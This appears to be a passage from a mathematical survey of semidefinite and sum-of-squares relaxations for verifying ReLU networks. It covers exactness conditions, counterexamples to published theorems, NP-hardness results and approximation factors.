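With several neurons, each one contributes a hyperboloid, and the input vectors have to reach the region that all of them allow. This projection has no general closed form. Zhang uses a version of the S-lemma for several constraints, which gives only a sufficient condition. For a layer with weight matrix W, clean input x̄ and target v̂, the SDP is exact if

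```
ρ < v̂min / (2(1 + κ))     and     maxᵢ |(Wx̄)ᵢ − v̂ᵢ| < v̂min² / (2ρκ),

where  κ = ‖W‖² ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞   and   v̂min is the smallest entry of v̂.
```

The relaxation is also exact if the clean input already hits the target, so that the distance is 0. This second result holds for any number of layers.

The assumptions exclude many cases, although Zhang calls them mild. WWᵀ must be invertible, so the layer can't have more neurons than inputs. Every entry of the target must be positive, and because κ is at least 1, ρ must be less than a quarter of the smallest entry. Every output vector in the target ball then has only positive entries, so **all the neurons are active at any solution, which makes the true problem convex**. It reduces to finding the point nearest to x̄ at which ‖Wx − v̂‖ ≤ ρ, which an ordinary convex solver can do without lifting. The theorem shows that the SDP finds this point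 too, which is not obvious, but it doesn't show that the SDP can determine which neurons should be active.

The theorem also doesn't apply to the original attack problem. In the limit that turns the ball into a half-space, the length of v̂ is ρ plus a constant. No entry of v̂ can exceed that length, so v̂min can't stay above 4ρ as ρ grows.

In Zhang's experiments on handwritten digits, each of 1,000 runs per setting took one image as the clean input and the hidden outputs of another image as the target. Such outputs normally include zeros, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. With one layer, the SDP was still most likely to be loose at intermediate ρ, as in the one-neuron analysis. For the first layer of a convolutional network, it had a rank-1 solution in up to 100% of runs, with lower rates at very small and very large ρ that Zhang attributes partly to numerical problems. A solution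 counted as rank 1 if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second. With two or more layers, the rate of rank-1 solutions was 0%. The solver for this network is a local search over rank-2 matrices, so it may have missed rank-1 solutions that exist, though Zhang reports that it otherwise succeeds consistently when the relaxation is exact.

A separate test, on a network with one layer of 50 neurons, approximated the half-space with large balls. The relaxed and actual distances agreed for ρ between 0.07 and 0.4 and for ρ of at least 60. For ρ between 0.4 and 60, the SDP's input missed the target ball but was still misclassified, so a loose relaxation can produce a usable attack.

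### Why a second layer usually spoils exactness

Zhang explains the effect of depth with a minimal example, y = max(0, v) applied after v = max(0, z). The second ReLU doesn't change the network's output, since v is already nonnegative, but it does change the SDP. With one layer, **v** has to lie in a ball around v̂**e**. With two, **y** has to lie in that ball, and **v** only has to satisfy the hyperboloid condition that **z** satisfied in the one-layer case.

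Suppose that z̄ is negative and that **v** has length ℓ and makes an angle θ with **e**. Complementarity then puts **z** at a distance of at least ℓ + |z̄| cos θ from the clean point. Leaning **v** away from **e** makes the second term smaller, so exactness depends on how fast ℓ has to grow in return. On the near side of a ball it grows quickly. On the hyperboloid the smallest permitted length is

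```
ℓ(θ) = (v̂² − ρ²) / (ρ + v̂ cos θ),
```

which grows more slowly. Zhang argues from the picture that the correct solution is generally a local minimum over the ball but not over the hyperboloid. Minimising the distance over θ turns this into two explicit conditions for 0 < ρ < v̂:

```
one layer:     |z̄| ≤ v̂(v̂ − ρ) / ρ
two layers:    |z̄| ≤ v̂(v̂ − ρ) / (v̂ + ρ)
```

As ρ shrinks to 0, the first limit goes to infinity, but the second never exceeds v̂. With one layer, a sufficiently precise target always makes the SDP exact. With two layers, a clean value of −v̂ or lower makes it loose for every ρ below v̂. For v̂ = 1 and z̄ = −2, the bounds are:

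| ρ | True distance | SDP, one layer | SDP, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.45 | 1.45 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.87 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.23 | 0.21 |

These errors depend on Zhang's SDP having no hidden-layer bounds. In the two-layer solution at ρ = 0.5, **v** has length 1.22 but a component of only 0.14 along **e**. The target allows no output above 1.5, so v² ≤ 1.5v is a valid constraint, and it rules this solution out. The example therefore shows why depth loosens the plain relaxation, but not that a deep SDP with good hidden-layer bounds must be loose.

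### One neuron in DeepSDP

In April 2025, Azuma and colleagues studied the verification problem itself, using DeepSDP without slope constraints. They consider a single neuron, a layer with ball or ellipsoid inputs, and a layer with box inputs and a diagonal weight matrix. In their proofs, they split the problem over Gram vectors into two stages, one for the input vectors and one for the output vectors. The goal is to show that some solution lies on the line through **e**.

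For one neuron, the geometry of the two stages takes only a few lines. Let the pre-activation have midpoint m and half-width r, so that **z** lies in a ball of radius r around m**e**. First hold **v** fixed, with length ℓ and angle θ to **e**. Complementarity says that **v**·**z** = ℓ², which puts **z** on a plane at distance ℓ from the origin, perpendicular to **v**. This plane meets the ball only if

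```
ℓ ≤ r + m cos θ.
```

We now choose **v** to maximize the output ℓ cos θ, which is at most (r + m cos θ) cos θ. If m ≥ 0, both factors are largest at θ = 0, so the best **v** lies along **e** and the output is r + m = u, the true maximum.

The 2025 theorem of Azuma and colleagues requires m ≥ 0, which for a neuron z = x + b means that the centre of the input interval is at least −b. When m is negative, turning **v** away from **e** permits a longer vector, so an argument about length alone fails. But the output also contains the factor cos θ, which shrinks as **v** turns. The product still has its maximum at θ = 0 as long as r ≥ 2|m|, which rearranges to l ≥ −3u, the threshold from the one-neuron calculation. On [−2, 1], for example, the SDP is exact even though the midpoint is −½ and the theorem doesn't apply.

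Neither condition covers objectives that also contain the pre-activation. For example, the SDP is loose for v − ¾z on [−1, 3], even though the interval's midpoint is positive.

### The ball theorem and its counterexample

For a layer with ellipsoidal inputs, the April 2025 paper states that DeepSDP is exact with no condition on the centre. A ball in one dimension is an interval, so the theorem would apply to the neuron on [−5, 1], where the bound is 1.125 and the true maximum is 1. **The theorem is therefore false as stated.**

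The gap can also occur when a neuron has more than one input. For a neuron with weight vector w and a ball of radius ε around x̄, the vector **z** can be anywhere within ε‖w‖ of (w·x̄ + b)**e**. This is the one-input problem with m = w·x̄ + b and r = ε‖w‖, so a neuron with a thousand inputs has the same gap if m = −2 and r = 3.

The error is in the lemma that moves the output vectors onto the line through **e**. Its proof uses optimality conditions whose coefficients depend on the output vectors, but it holds those coefficients fixed while the vectors move. The interval [−5, 1] shows why this is invalid. The optimal **v** there has length 1.5 and cos θ = ¾. The length of **v** can be at most 3 − 2 cos θ, so turning **v** to point along **e** lowers the limit from 1.5 to 1. Keeping the old limit would give an output of 1.5, which no feasible matrix attains.

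A journal version of the work appeared in 2026. Azuma and colleagues cite that version in their July 2026 paper and describe its ellipsoid result for a single neuron, again without any condition on the centre, so the same counterexample applies to their description. For one neuron and the objective v, the correct hypothesis is l ≥ −3u, with l and u computed from the ball. Imposing it on each neuron would not guarantee exactness for a whole layer, since three neurons with weights in three different directions can leave a gap even when the ball is centred at zero. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), a method for larger networks, also has an exact case for ball inputs.

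### Box inputs with diagonal weights

The third result of 2025, by Azuma and colleagues, is that DeepSDP is exact if the inputs lie in a box, the weight matrix is diagonal, and each neuron satisfies their centre condition. The result is sound, because it adds almost nothing to the one-neuron case. Under these conditions each neuron depends only on its own input, so the constraints link different neurons only through the constant 1. By the completion theorem, the SDP then splits without loss into one 3×3 matrix per neuron, and the bound is the sum of the separate bounds.

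The one-neuron calculation gives a sharper version. After deleting the inactive neurons, the bound is exact if and only if l ≥ −3u for every neuron with a positive weight in the objective. Neurons with negative weights need no condition because the SDP always computes the smallest output exactly. However, the restriction to diagonal weights is severe, since an exact method could solve the same problem by evaluating both ends of each interval and adding up the results.

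### Certificates with polynomial multipliers

The 2026 paper changes the relaxation instead of narrowing the class of networks further. It uses sum-of-squares (SOS) relaxations, which extend the certificates behind DeepSDP. A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals q₁² + … + q_N² for some polynomials q₁, …, q_N. It is then nonnegative everywhere, and an SDP can search for such a representation. To prove that γ is an upper bound, one looks for an identity

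```
γ − objective = σ₀ + Σ σⱼgⱼ + Σ τₖhₖ,
```

where gⱼ ≥ 0 are the inequality constraints and hₖ = 0 the equality constraints. The σ's are sums of squares and the τ's are arbitrary polynomials. As with DeepSDP, the right-hand side is nonnegative on every real run, which proves the bound.

The relaxation of order ω allows every term to have degree up to 2ω. At order 1, the multipliers of quadratic constraints are constants, and the certificate is the same as DeepSDP's if the list of constraints is the same. At order 2, a linear inequality can be multiplied by squares of linear functions, and a complementarity constraint by any quadratic. This makes the SDP much larger. With 100 variables, the matrix for σ₀ has 5,151 rows, one for each monomial up to degree 2, compared with 101 at order 1.

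Azuma and colleagues impose the box through linear constraints only. At order 2 the quadratic interval constraint follows from them, by the identity

```
(u − l)(x − l)(u − x) = (u − x)²(x − l) + (x − l)²(u − x).
```

For one neuron with one input, order 2 removes the need for any centre condition. Take an interval [l, 1] with l as negative as you like. Then

```
1 − v = (1 − v)² + (1 − v)²·v + v²·(1 − z) − v·v(v − z).
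```

The first term is a square, the second and third are squares multiplied by the constraints v ≥ 0 and z ≤ 1, and the last is a multiple of the complementarity constraint. The lower limit l does not appear, so the identity proves v ≤ 1 on [l, 1] for every l ≤ −5. On [−5, 1], DeepSDP can only prove v ≤ 1.125.

The triangle cut has a similar certificate. For l < 0 < u, write A = v/u, B = (v − z)/|l| and S = A + B, so that the cut reads S ≤ 1. Up to multiples of the complementarity term,

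```
1 − S = (1 − S)²(1 + A + B) + A²(u − z)/u + B²(z − l)/|l|.
```

The triangle is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph, so with one input the order-2 relaxation is exact for every linear objective in z and v, including v − ¾z.

### Neurons that share inputs in pairs

The 2026 theorem concerns layers in which the undecided neurons, those with l < 0 < u, share few inputs. After eliminating the other neurons, Azuma and colleagues draw an input-sharing graph, with a vertex for each undecided neuron and an edge between any two that share an input. The diagonal case of 2025 gives a graph without edges. The new theorem allows the graph to be a matching, in which each neuron has at most one edge.

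Each pair must also be what the paper calls a regular rank-one edge. "Rank-one" means that the shared inputs affect both neurons through the same weighted sum, which the authors rescale to a number t in [−1, 1]. The two pre-activations become

```
z₁ = p₁ + α₁t,      z₂ = p₂ + α₂t,
```

where p₁ and p₂ depend only on each neuron's private inputs and range over intervals of their own. "Regular" means that for every fixed t, the private inputs can still make each pre-activation either positive or negative. A neuron without private inputs can't satisfy this, because fixing t would fix its pre-activation.

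Any linear terms in the objective that involve a pair's inputs must also depend on those inputs only through p₁, p₂ and t. By the main theorem, the order-2 relaxation with one certificate per component is exact if these conditions hold and each isolated neuron satisfies one of the 2025 conditions.

Different components share no variables, so the optimum is the sum of the components' optima, and their certificates can be added. The main step is to handle the pairs. For fixed t the two neurons are independent, and regularity makes the set of possible values vary linearly with t on each side of the ReLU's corner. The convex hull of the pair's values therefore consists of weighted averages of the values possible at t = −1 and at t = 1. Azuma and colleagues deduce that every valid linear inequality for the pair is a sum of valid inequalities for the separate neurons, each of which may also involve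 t. They take order-2 certificates for these one-neuron inequalities from the 2025 results.

### The appendix example

The paper illustrates the theorem with four inputs in [−1, 1] and four neurons:

```
v₁ = max(0, ½x₁ + x₂)         v₃ = max(0, x₄)
v₂ = max(0, −½x₁ + x₃)        v₄ = max(0, x₂ + 2)

maximise  v₁ + 2v₂ − v₃ + v₄
```

Neuron 4 is always active, so v₄ can be replaced with x₂ + 2. Neurons 1 and 2 share x₁, and neuron 3 shares nothing with the other undecided neurons, so the graph is a matching with one edge. Here t = x₁, while x₂ and x₃ are private. The shared part moves each pre-activation by at most ½ and the private part by up to 1 in either direction, so the edge is regular.

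We can find the optimum by hand. The best choice for neuron 3 is x₄ = −1, which gives v₃ = 0. Raising x₂ or x₃ never lowers the total, so we set both to 1. Then v₁ = 1 + ½x₁, v₂ = 1 − ½x₁ and v₄ = 3, and the total is 6 − ½x₁. Its maximum is **6.5**, at x₁ = −1.

Order 1 doesn't reach this value. The Gram vectors (−0.909, 0.416), (0.99, 0.141) and (0.994, −0.109) for x₁, x₂ and x₃ satisfy the interval constraints and give an objective of more than 6.508 in the basic SDP with neuron 4 eliminated. Azuma and colleagues solved the order-2 problem for the pair with a standard SDP solver and got an optimal objective of 0 for the remaining gap, with errors of at most 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ in the coefficients of the identity. This is good numerical evidence for exactness in this instance, but it isn't a proof because the identity was verified only approximately.

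### A counterexample to the 2026 theorem

Changing one output weight in the example is enough to contradict the theorem. Give v₂ a weight of 1 instead of 2. None of the hypotheses depends on this weight, so they all still hold. With x₂ = x₃ = 1 and v₃ = 0, the total is now (1 + ½x₁) + (1 − ½x₁) + 3 = 5 for every x₁, and 5 is the maximum. After removing neuron 3 and the constant, an exact bound needs a certificate for

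```
3 − x₂ − v₁ − v₂ ≥ 0.
```

No such certificate exists at any order. Suppose there were one. Set x₂ = x₃ = 1, v₁ = 1 + ½x₁ and v₂ = 1 − ½x₁. For x₁ strictly between −1 and 1, these are actual runs of the network on which the left-hand side is 0, so every term on the right must also be 0. The constraints 1 ± x₁, 1 + x₂, 1 + x₃, v₁ and v₂ are all strictly positive there, so their multipliers must vanish, and so must σ₀. A polynomial that vanishes on a segment vanishes on the whole line through it, so they are all 0 at x₁ = −2, where v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 2. This point is outside the box, but the certificate is a polynomial identity, so it must hold there too.

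Now let x₁ = −2 + δ for a small positive δ, with x₂ = x₃ = 1, v₂ = 1 − ½x₁ and v₁ still 0. Both complementarity terms are still 0, and the left-hand side is ½δ. On the right, a sum of squares that is 0 at a point grows at most in proportion to δ² nearby, so the terms from the previous step are negligible compared with ½δ. The constraints 1 − x₂, 1 − x₃ and v₂ − z₂ are 0. The remaining term, a nonnegative multiplier times v₁ − z₁ = −½δ, can't be positive, so the two sides can't be equal.

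The order-2 optimum is strictly greater than 5. For these constraints, a compactness argument shows that the limit of bounds certifiable at a given order is itself certifiable at that order. Since 5 has no order-2 certificate, certified order-2 bounds cannot approach it. This argument does not give the size of the gap, which may be too small for a solver to detect. At order 1 the gap is at least 0.118, as shown by a Gram vector for x₁ that is perpendicular to **e**. As the order increases, the bounds converge to 5 without reaching it.

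The proof fails where it applies the 2025 results to the separate neurons. For box inputs, those results cover neurons with one input each, but each neuron in the 2026 proof has two, t and p. The 2026 paper restates the earlier theorem as if it covered any number of inputs. The proof needs the inequality v₁ ≤ 1 + ½x₁, and the argument above, with minor changes, shows that this inequality has no certificate either. All the undecided pre-activations in this example have midpoint 0, so the centre condition is not the missing hypothesis. Isolated neurons with several inputs have the same problem when the objective contains linear terms. Multiplying pairs of constraints, for instance (v₁ − z₁)(1 + x₁) ≥ 0, would remove this particular obstruction, because both factors are negative at the point just outside the box.

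The geometric part of the paper doesn't depend on the faulty step. For a regular rank-one pair, the worst case of an allowed linear objective always occurs at t = −1 or t = 1, with each neuron at an end of its range or at its corner. Checking these three candidates per neuron at each of the two values of t gives the exact optimum without an SDP. Azuma and colleagues leave open the cases of larger trees, cycles, and pairs with more than one shared direction. In a fully connected layer with no zero weights, all undecided neurons share every input, so the graph is a matching only if at most two neurons are undecided. Even with two, the pair has no private inputs, so the edge can't be regular.

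## Proofs that a gap must remain

Adding a triangle cut, a hidden-layer bound or a slope constraint to the SDP closed several gaps in the earlier examples. A network with two inputs and six neurons still has a gap after all of these constraints are added. Verifying larger networks of the same kind is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no list of constraints that keeps the SDP small can close the gap for all of them.

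### Three directions in a disc

Take unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ in the plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Give each one two neurons without biases, one with pre-activation wₖ·x and the other with −wₖ·x. Since max(0, t) + max(0, −t) = |t|, the sum of the six outputs is

```
|w₁·x| + |w₂·x| + |w₃·x|,
```

and the task is to maximise it over the unit disc, ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1. With the right choice of signs, the sum equals (±w₁ ± w₂ ± w₃)·x, so its maximum is the length of the longest such combination. If all three signs agree, the vectors cancel. Otherwise one sign differs from the other two, and the combination is 2wₖ or −2wₖ for some k. The true maximum is therefore 2, which the input x = w₁ attains with 1 + ½ + ½.

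In the SDP, the disc limits the squared lengths of the two input vectors to a total of 1. Choose the Gram vectors

```
e = (1, 0, 0),    x₁ = (0, 1/√2, 0),    x₂ = (0, 0, 1/√2).
```

Both input vectors are perpendicular to **e**, so the first row of the matrix describes the input x = 0, for which a real network outputs 0. But the pre-activation vector for a direction w is (0, w/√2), which has length 1/√2, and the top of its complementarity sphere is

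```
v = (1, w) / (2√2).
```

Each of the six outputs is therefore 1/(2√2), or about 0.354, and **the SDP value is 3/√2 ≈ 2.121, compared with a true maximum of 2.**

No feasible matrix gives a higher value. Within each pair the pre-activations cancel, so the objective is at most the sum of the lengths of three vectors, one per direction. The squares of these lengths add up to 3/2 times the total squared length of the inputs, and this product is at most 3/2. The sum of the three lengths is therefore at most √(3 · 3/2) = 3/√2.

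The negated neurons make the formulas simpler but don't cause the gap. Because the three directions add up to zero, removing the negated neurons halves both the true maximum, to 1, and the bound, to 1.061.

### No constraint on two neurons helps

For any two of the six neurons, with directions a and b, the products of their Gram vectors are

```
vₐ·v_b                  =  (1 + a·b)/8
vₐ·(v_b − z_b)          =  (1 − a·b)/8
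(vₐ − zₐ)·(v_b − z_b)   =  (1 + a·b)/8.
```

Since a·b lies between −1 and 1, none of these is negative. The solution therefore satisfies all the product constraints, which together with complementarity imply all the slope constraints. It also satisfies the triangle cuts, which allow an output of ½ at z = 0. It satisfies the hidden-layer bounds v² ≤ v as well, since V is ¼ and v is 0.354. Adding all these constraints to the SDP therefore leaves its value at 2.121.

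P satisfies every quadratic constraint, known or not, that holds for two ReLUs with pre-activations in [−1, 1]. To see this, suppose that each neuron's pre-activation is 1/√2 in half of a set of runs and −1/√2 in the other half, and that the product of the two signs averages a·b. Averaging the lifted matrices of these runs gives exactly the entries that P has for this pair of neurons, so any quadratic constraint that holds in every run also holds for P.

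This construction fails for three directions at once. The three signs would need pairwise products that average −½ each, or −1.5 in total. But among any three signs at least two agree, so their pairwise products never add up to less than −1. A constraint that rules out this solution must therefore involve all three directions, or else combine two neurons with the shape of the disc. (The disc matters because two directions 120 degrees apart can both have pre-activation 1/√2 only if the input has length √2.)

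### Maximum cut inside a one-layer network

With m directions as the rows of a matrix W, and a pair of neurons for each, the verification problem is to maximise ‖Wx‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Wx, over the unit ball. Choosing signs as before turns this into

```
f*  =  max ‖Wᵀs‖₂      over all s with entries ±1.
```

Any graph can be encoded in W, with one direction for each vertex and one input for each edge. Each edge's column has 1 in the row of one endpoint, −1 in the row of the other, and 0 elsewhere. The edge's entry in Wᵀs is then ±2 if its endpoints have different signs and 0 if they have the same sign. So f*² is four times the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the vertices are divided into two. Finding that number is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. The three-direction example is, up to rotation and scale, the maximum cut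 problem for a triangle, where no division of the vertices into two groups separates the endpoints of all three edges.

An SDP of polynomial size that was exact for every such network would therefore imply P = NP, provided that an algorithm could construct it and solve it accurately in polynomial time. High precision isn't necessary, because f*² is always a multiple of 4. There is an exact convex formulation that uses completely positive matrices, but it isn't an SDP of this kind.

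*Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) traces this problem to an earlier form, finding the longest vector in a zonotope (a sum of line segments), which Bodlaender and colleagues proved NP-hard in 1990. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, show that it stays NP-hard when all weights are integers and each neuron has at most nine nonzero input weights. They also derive lower bounds on the running time from the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, requires exponential time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI has since published a disproof of that hypothesis, formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. Those lower bounds therefore no longer have a secure basis, but the NP-hardness results don't depend on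 the hypothesis.

The SDP also leaves a gap on some problems that are easy to solve exactly, including the three-direction network. For a fixed number of inputs, an exact algorithm can list the regions where no pre-activation changes sign, and the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. The three-direction network has six such regions, each a sector of the disc, and checking them gives the exact answer of 2.

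### On a ball, the gap is at most about 25%

The same family of networks also has a guarantee. Write A = WWᵀ. Replacing each sign sₖ with a unit vector uₖ gives a relaxation of the sign problem, and its value is the square of the SDP bound:

```
f*²          =  max  Σ Aₖₗ sₖ sₗ        with  sₖ = ±1
(SDP bound)² =  max  Σ Aₖₗ uₖ·uₗ        with  ‖uₖ‖ = 1
```

To see the second line, write the length of each pre-activation vector as its inner product with a unit vector uₖ, then choose the best input vectors for given uₖ. Nesterov proved in 1998 that the second maximum is at most π/2 times the first whenever A is positive semidefinite, which WWᵀ always is. Taking square roots gives

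```
f*  ≤  SDP bound  ≤  √(π/2) · f*  ≈  1.253 f*.
```

There is also a short direct proof. Let X be the matrix of input products in an optimal SDP solution, and draw a random input x from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance X. For each direction w, the average of |w·x| is √(2/π) times √(wᵀXw), so the average of ‖Wx‖₁ is √(2/π) times the SDP bound. But ‖Wx‖₁ is at most f*‖x‖₂ for every x, and the average length of x is at most 1 because the diagonal of X sums to at most 1. Combining these facts gives the inequality. The proof also yields an attack, because at least one possible sample, rescaled to length 1, reaches about 80% of the SDP bound.

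The same calculation gives the same factor without pairing, for any one-hidden-layer network with no biases and nonnegative output weights. The inputs are the inner products of a random normal vector g with the input Gram vectors, with all their signs reversed if g·**e** is negative.

How close to 1.253 can the ratio get? With only two directions the SDP is exact on a ball, and with three it can be off by 6%, as in the example. The worst cases have many unit directions spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. As the number of directions grows, the ratios approach these values:

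| Number of inputs | SDP bound ÷ truth | Triangle LP bound ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 3.87 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 12.5 |

Slope constraints, product constraints, triangle cuts and hidden-layer bounds don't improve the bounds in the SDP column. For paired neurons on a centred ball, some optimal solution has x = 0 and every output at the top of its sphere. The products are then ¼(‖**z**ᵢ‖‖**z**ⱼ‖ ± **z**ᵢ·**z**ⱼ), which are nonnegative by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two kinds of upper bound hold as in the example.

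Briët, Regev and Saket proved in 2017 that approximating this maximum within any factor below √(π/2) is NP-hard. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) applies this result to neural networks. Extra constraints that keep the SDP solvable in polynomial time can therefore tighten the bound for particular networks, but they can't lower the worst-case factor unless P = NP.

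### Boxes and Grothendieck's constant

The factor is larger when the inputs lie in a box. In the running example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Adding neurons for −z₁ and −z₂ makes the four outputs sum to |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, which is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so the maximum is 2. In the SDP, each input vector can have length 1. If the two vectors are perpendicular to each other and to **e**, the sum is √2 + √2, or about 2.83. The ratio is √2, already above the worst case for a ball.

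The random-input proof fails here because a normal sample can fall outside the box. We need Grothendieck's inequality instead, which compares sums of products of numbers with the corresponding sums of inner products of vectors. For paired neurons on the box [−1, 1]ᵈ, the SDP is exactly the vector problem in that inequality, and the worst-case ratio is Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown but is below 1.783.

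Raghavendra and Steurer showed in 2009 that improving on this constant is NP-hard too, if the unique games conjecture holds. That condition may no longer be needed, since *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) cites a September 2026 OpenAI preprint titled "The unique games theorem".

### Which networks the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues proved both factors for Lipschitz constants. Their theorems cover networks with one hidden layer and compare the SDP with what they call the formal Lipschitz constant, the largest gradient over all patterns of active and inactive neurons, including patterns that no input produces. For ReLU networks without biases and with nonnegative output weights, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that the formal constant, the true constant and the maximum output over the unit ball are equal, and the SDP of Wang and colleagues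 for ball inputs has the same value as the basic SDP.

With negative output weights, the formal constant can be much larger than the true Lipschitz constant. The network max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but its formal constant is 1 because it counts patterns in which one neuron is active and the other is not. A bound within 25% of the formal constant can therefore still be far from the true one.

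On trained digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues found smaller errors than the worst case for box inputs. With 16 hidden neurons, the SDP bound on the Lipschitz constant was 185.2, about 6% above the 175.2 found by trying every activation pattern. With 256 neurons, the SDP bound was 425.0, and the largest gradient in a random sample of inputs was 307.0. For an eight-layer network, the two values were 8,327 and 1,131. No constant-factor guarantee is known for the deeper network, and the sampled value may be well below its true Lipschitz constant.

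Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time relaxation can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the true Lipschitz constant for every ReLU network with two hidden layers. Deciding whether a one-hidden-layer network with output weights of both signs ever produces a positive output is NP-hard. Applying one more ReLU to that output gives a network whose Lipschitz constant is zero exactly when the original output is never positive. Any multiplicative approximation would distinguish zero from a positive number, so *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

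The same difficulty affects robustness certificates for networks with only one hidden layer, because a certificate depends on the sign of a margin, not on the relative error of the bound. If we subtract 2.1 from the output of the three-direction network, the true maximum is −0.1, so the output is always negative. The SDP bound, which was 6% too high before the subtraction, is now about 0.021, which is too weak to prove this.

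### The barrier for relaxations that treat one neuron at a time

NP-hardness limits every polynomial-time method. Methods that relax each neuron separately face a further limit, which is often more severe in practice. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studies methods that replace each activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on an interval. The triangle LP is the best method of this type for the ReLU when the intervals are given.

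Salman and colleagues prove that the Lagrangian dual of the original nonconvex problem, with a multiplier on each equation v = max(0, z), gives exactly the same bound as the triangle LP. The multipliers in such a dual are attached to linear expressions in v and z, and a linear expression has the same optimum over the ReLU's graph as over the graph's convex hull. DeepSDP is also a Lagrangian dual, but of a quadratic description, so this theorem doesn't apply to it.

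An experiment to test how much this limit matters used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the triangle LPs with the tightest intervals the method can compute. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers, trained on adversarial examples and tested with pixel changes of up to 0.1, an attack caused errors on 15.9% of test images. The best LP guaranteed only an error rate of at most 61.6%. An exact search with a one-hour time limit lowered this bound to 34.4%, so much of the LP's gap came from the relaxation and not from weak attacks. For a network trained to have a small LP bound, that bound was 17.2% and the exact error rate was 14.5%.

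In the three-direction example, the triangle LP gives a bound of 3, because at x = 0 each triangle allows an output of ½ and the LP lets all six neurons reach it together. The tighter single-neuron relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues uses all the inputs of a neuron instead of only their weighted sum, but this doesn't help on the disc. The inputs w and −w both lie in the disc and give outputs of 1 and 0, so their average, x = 0 with output ½, belongs to every convex relaxation of that neuron. Any method that combines separate convex relaxations of the six neurons therefore allows a total of 3.

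The SDP avoids this because all six pre-activation vectors are combinations of the same two input vectors, whose total squared length is limited. The three directions can't all have pre-activation vectors of length 1, so the bound drops from 3 to 2.121. For evenly spread directions, the ratio of the LP bound to the true value grows as the square root of the number of inputs, while the SDP's ratio never exceeds 1.253.

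The LP accepts a point if each neuron's values are an average of real runs, even when no set of runs works for all the neurons together. The SDP inevitably fails in a similar way with more neurons. Even with every two-neuron constraint, it accepts the three-direction solution, because a suitable set of runs exists for each pair of neurons but not for the three directions together. Constraints on three neurons would remove this solution, but by the hardness results, no fixed group size is enough for all networks unless P = NP.

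## An exact convex formulation and the constraints it needs

An exact convex formulation can exist even though verification is NP-hard, because convex problems can also be hard to solve. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) rewrites the verification problem as a linear program over completely positive matrices, which are sums of outer products yyᵀ of nonnegative vectors y. All the constraints that describe the network are linear. Weakening the requirement that the matrix be completely positive gives an SDP that is often much tighter than the basic one.

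### Splitting, slack variables and squared equations

A pre-activation z is the difference between two nonnegative numbers: the output v = max(0, z), and n = max(0, −z), which is the quantity v − z from earlier sections. In this notation, complementarity becomes vn = 0. Inputs can be negative too, so each input splits into x⁺ − x⁻ in the same way. Each inequality that defines the input set gets a slack variable, a nonnegative number equal to the difference between its two sides. The verification problem is now

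```
maximise    c·vᴸ
subject to  A(x⁺ − x⁻) + s = a
            v¹ − n¹ = W¹(x⁺ − x⁻) + b¹
            vᵏ − nᵏ = Wᵏvᵏ⁻¹ + bᵏ            for k = 2, …, L
            vᵢnᵢ = 0,   xⱼ⁺xⱼ⁻ = 0
            x⁺, x⁻, s, v, n ≥ 0
```

(Brown and colleagues print the first layer with x⁺ as its only input, which is right only if no input is negative.)

Next, collect all the variables in one vector y and write each linear equation as g·y = h. Every solution also satisfies the squared equation (g·y)² = h². Lifting both versions gives

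```
maximise    P[c·vᴸ]
subject to  P[g·y] = h,   P[(g·y)²] = h²      for every linear equation
            P[vᵢnᵢ] = 0,  P[xⱼ⁺xⱼ⁻] = 0
            P[1] = 1,     P completely positive
```

where P[·] again stands for the matching entry of P or combination of entries.

### Why the optimum equals f*

Burer (2008), in *On the copositive representation of binary and continuous nonconvex quadratic programs*, proved that programs of this type have the same optimal value as the nonconvex problems they come from. The proof writes P as a sum of outer products of nonnegative vectors (ξₖ, yₖ), where ξₖ belongs to the row for the constant 1. For each linear equation, the constraints then say

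```
Σ ξₖ² = 1,     Σ ξₖ(g·yₖ) = h,     Σ (g·yₖ)² = h².
```

The square of the middle sum equals the product of the other two, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds with equality. This means g·yₖ is proportional to ξₖ, and the factor must be h, so g·yₖ = hξₖ for every k. Whenever ξₖ is positive, yₖ/ξₖ then satisfies all the linear equations. It also satisfies complementarity, because the products vᵢnᵢ sum to zero over all k and none is negative, so each must be zero.

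Each yₖ/ξₖ is thus an actual run of the network from an allowed input, and P[c·vᴸ] is the average of c·vᴸ over these runs, with weights ξₖ², so it can't exceed f*. Terms with ξₖ = 0 add nothing to the first row of P, the only part of P that appears in the objective.

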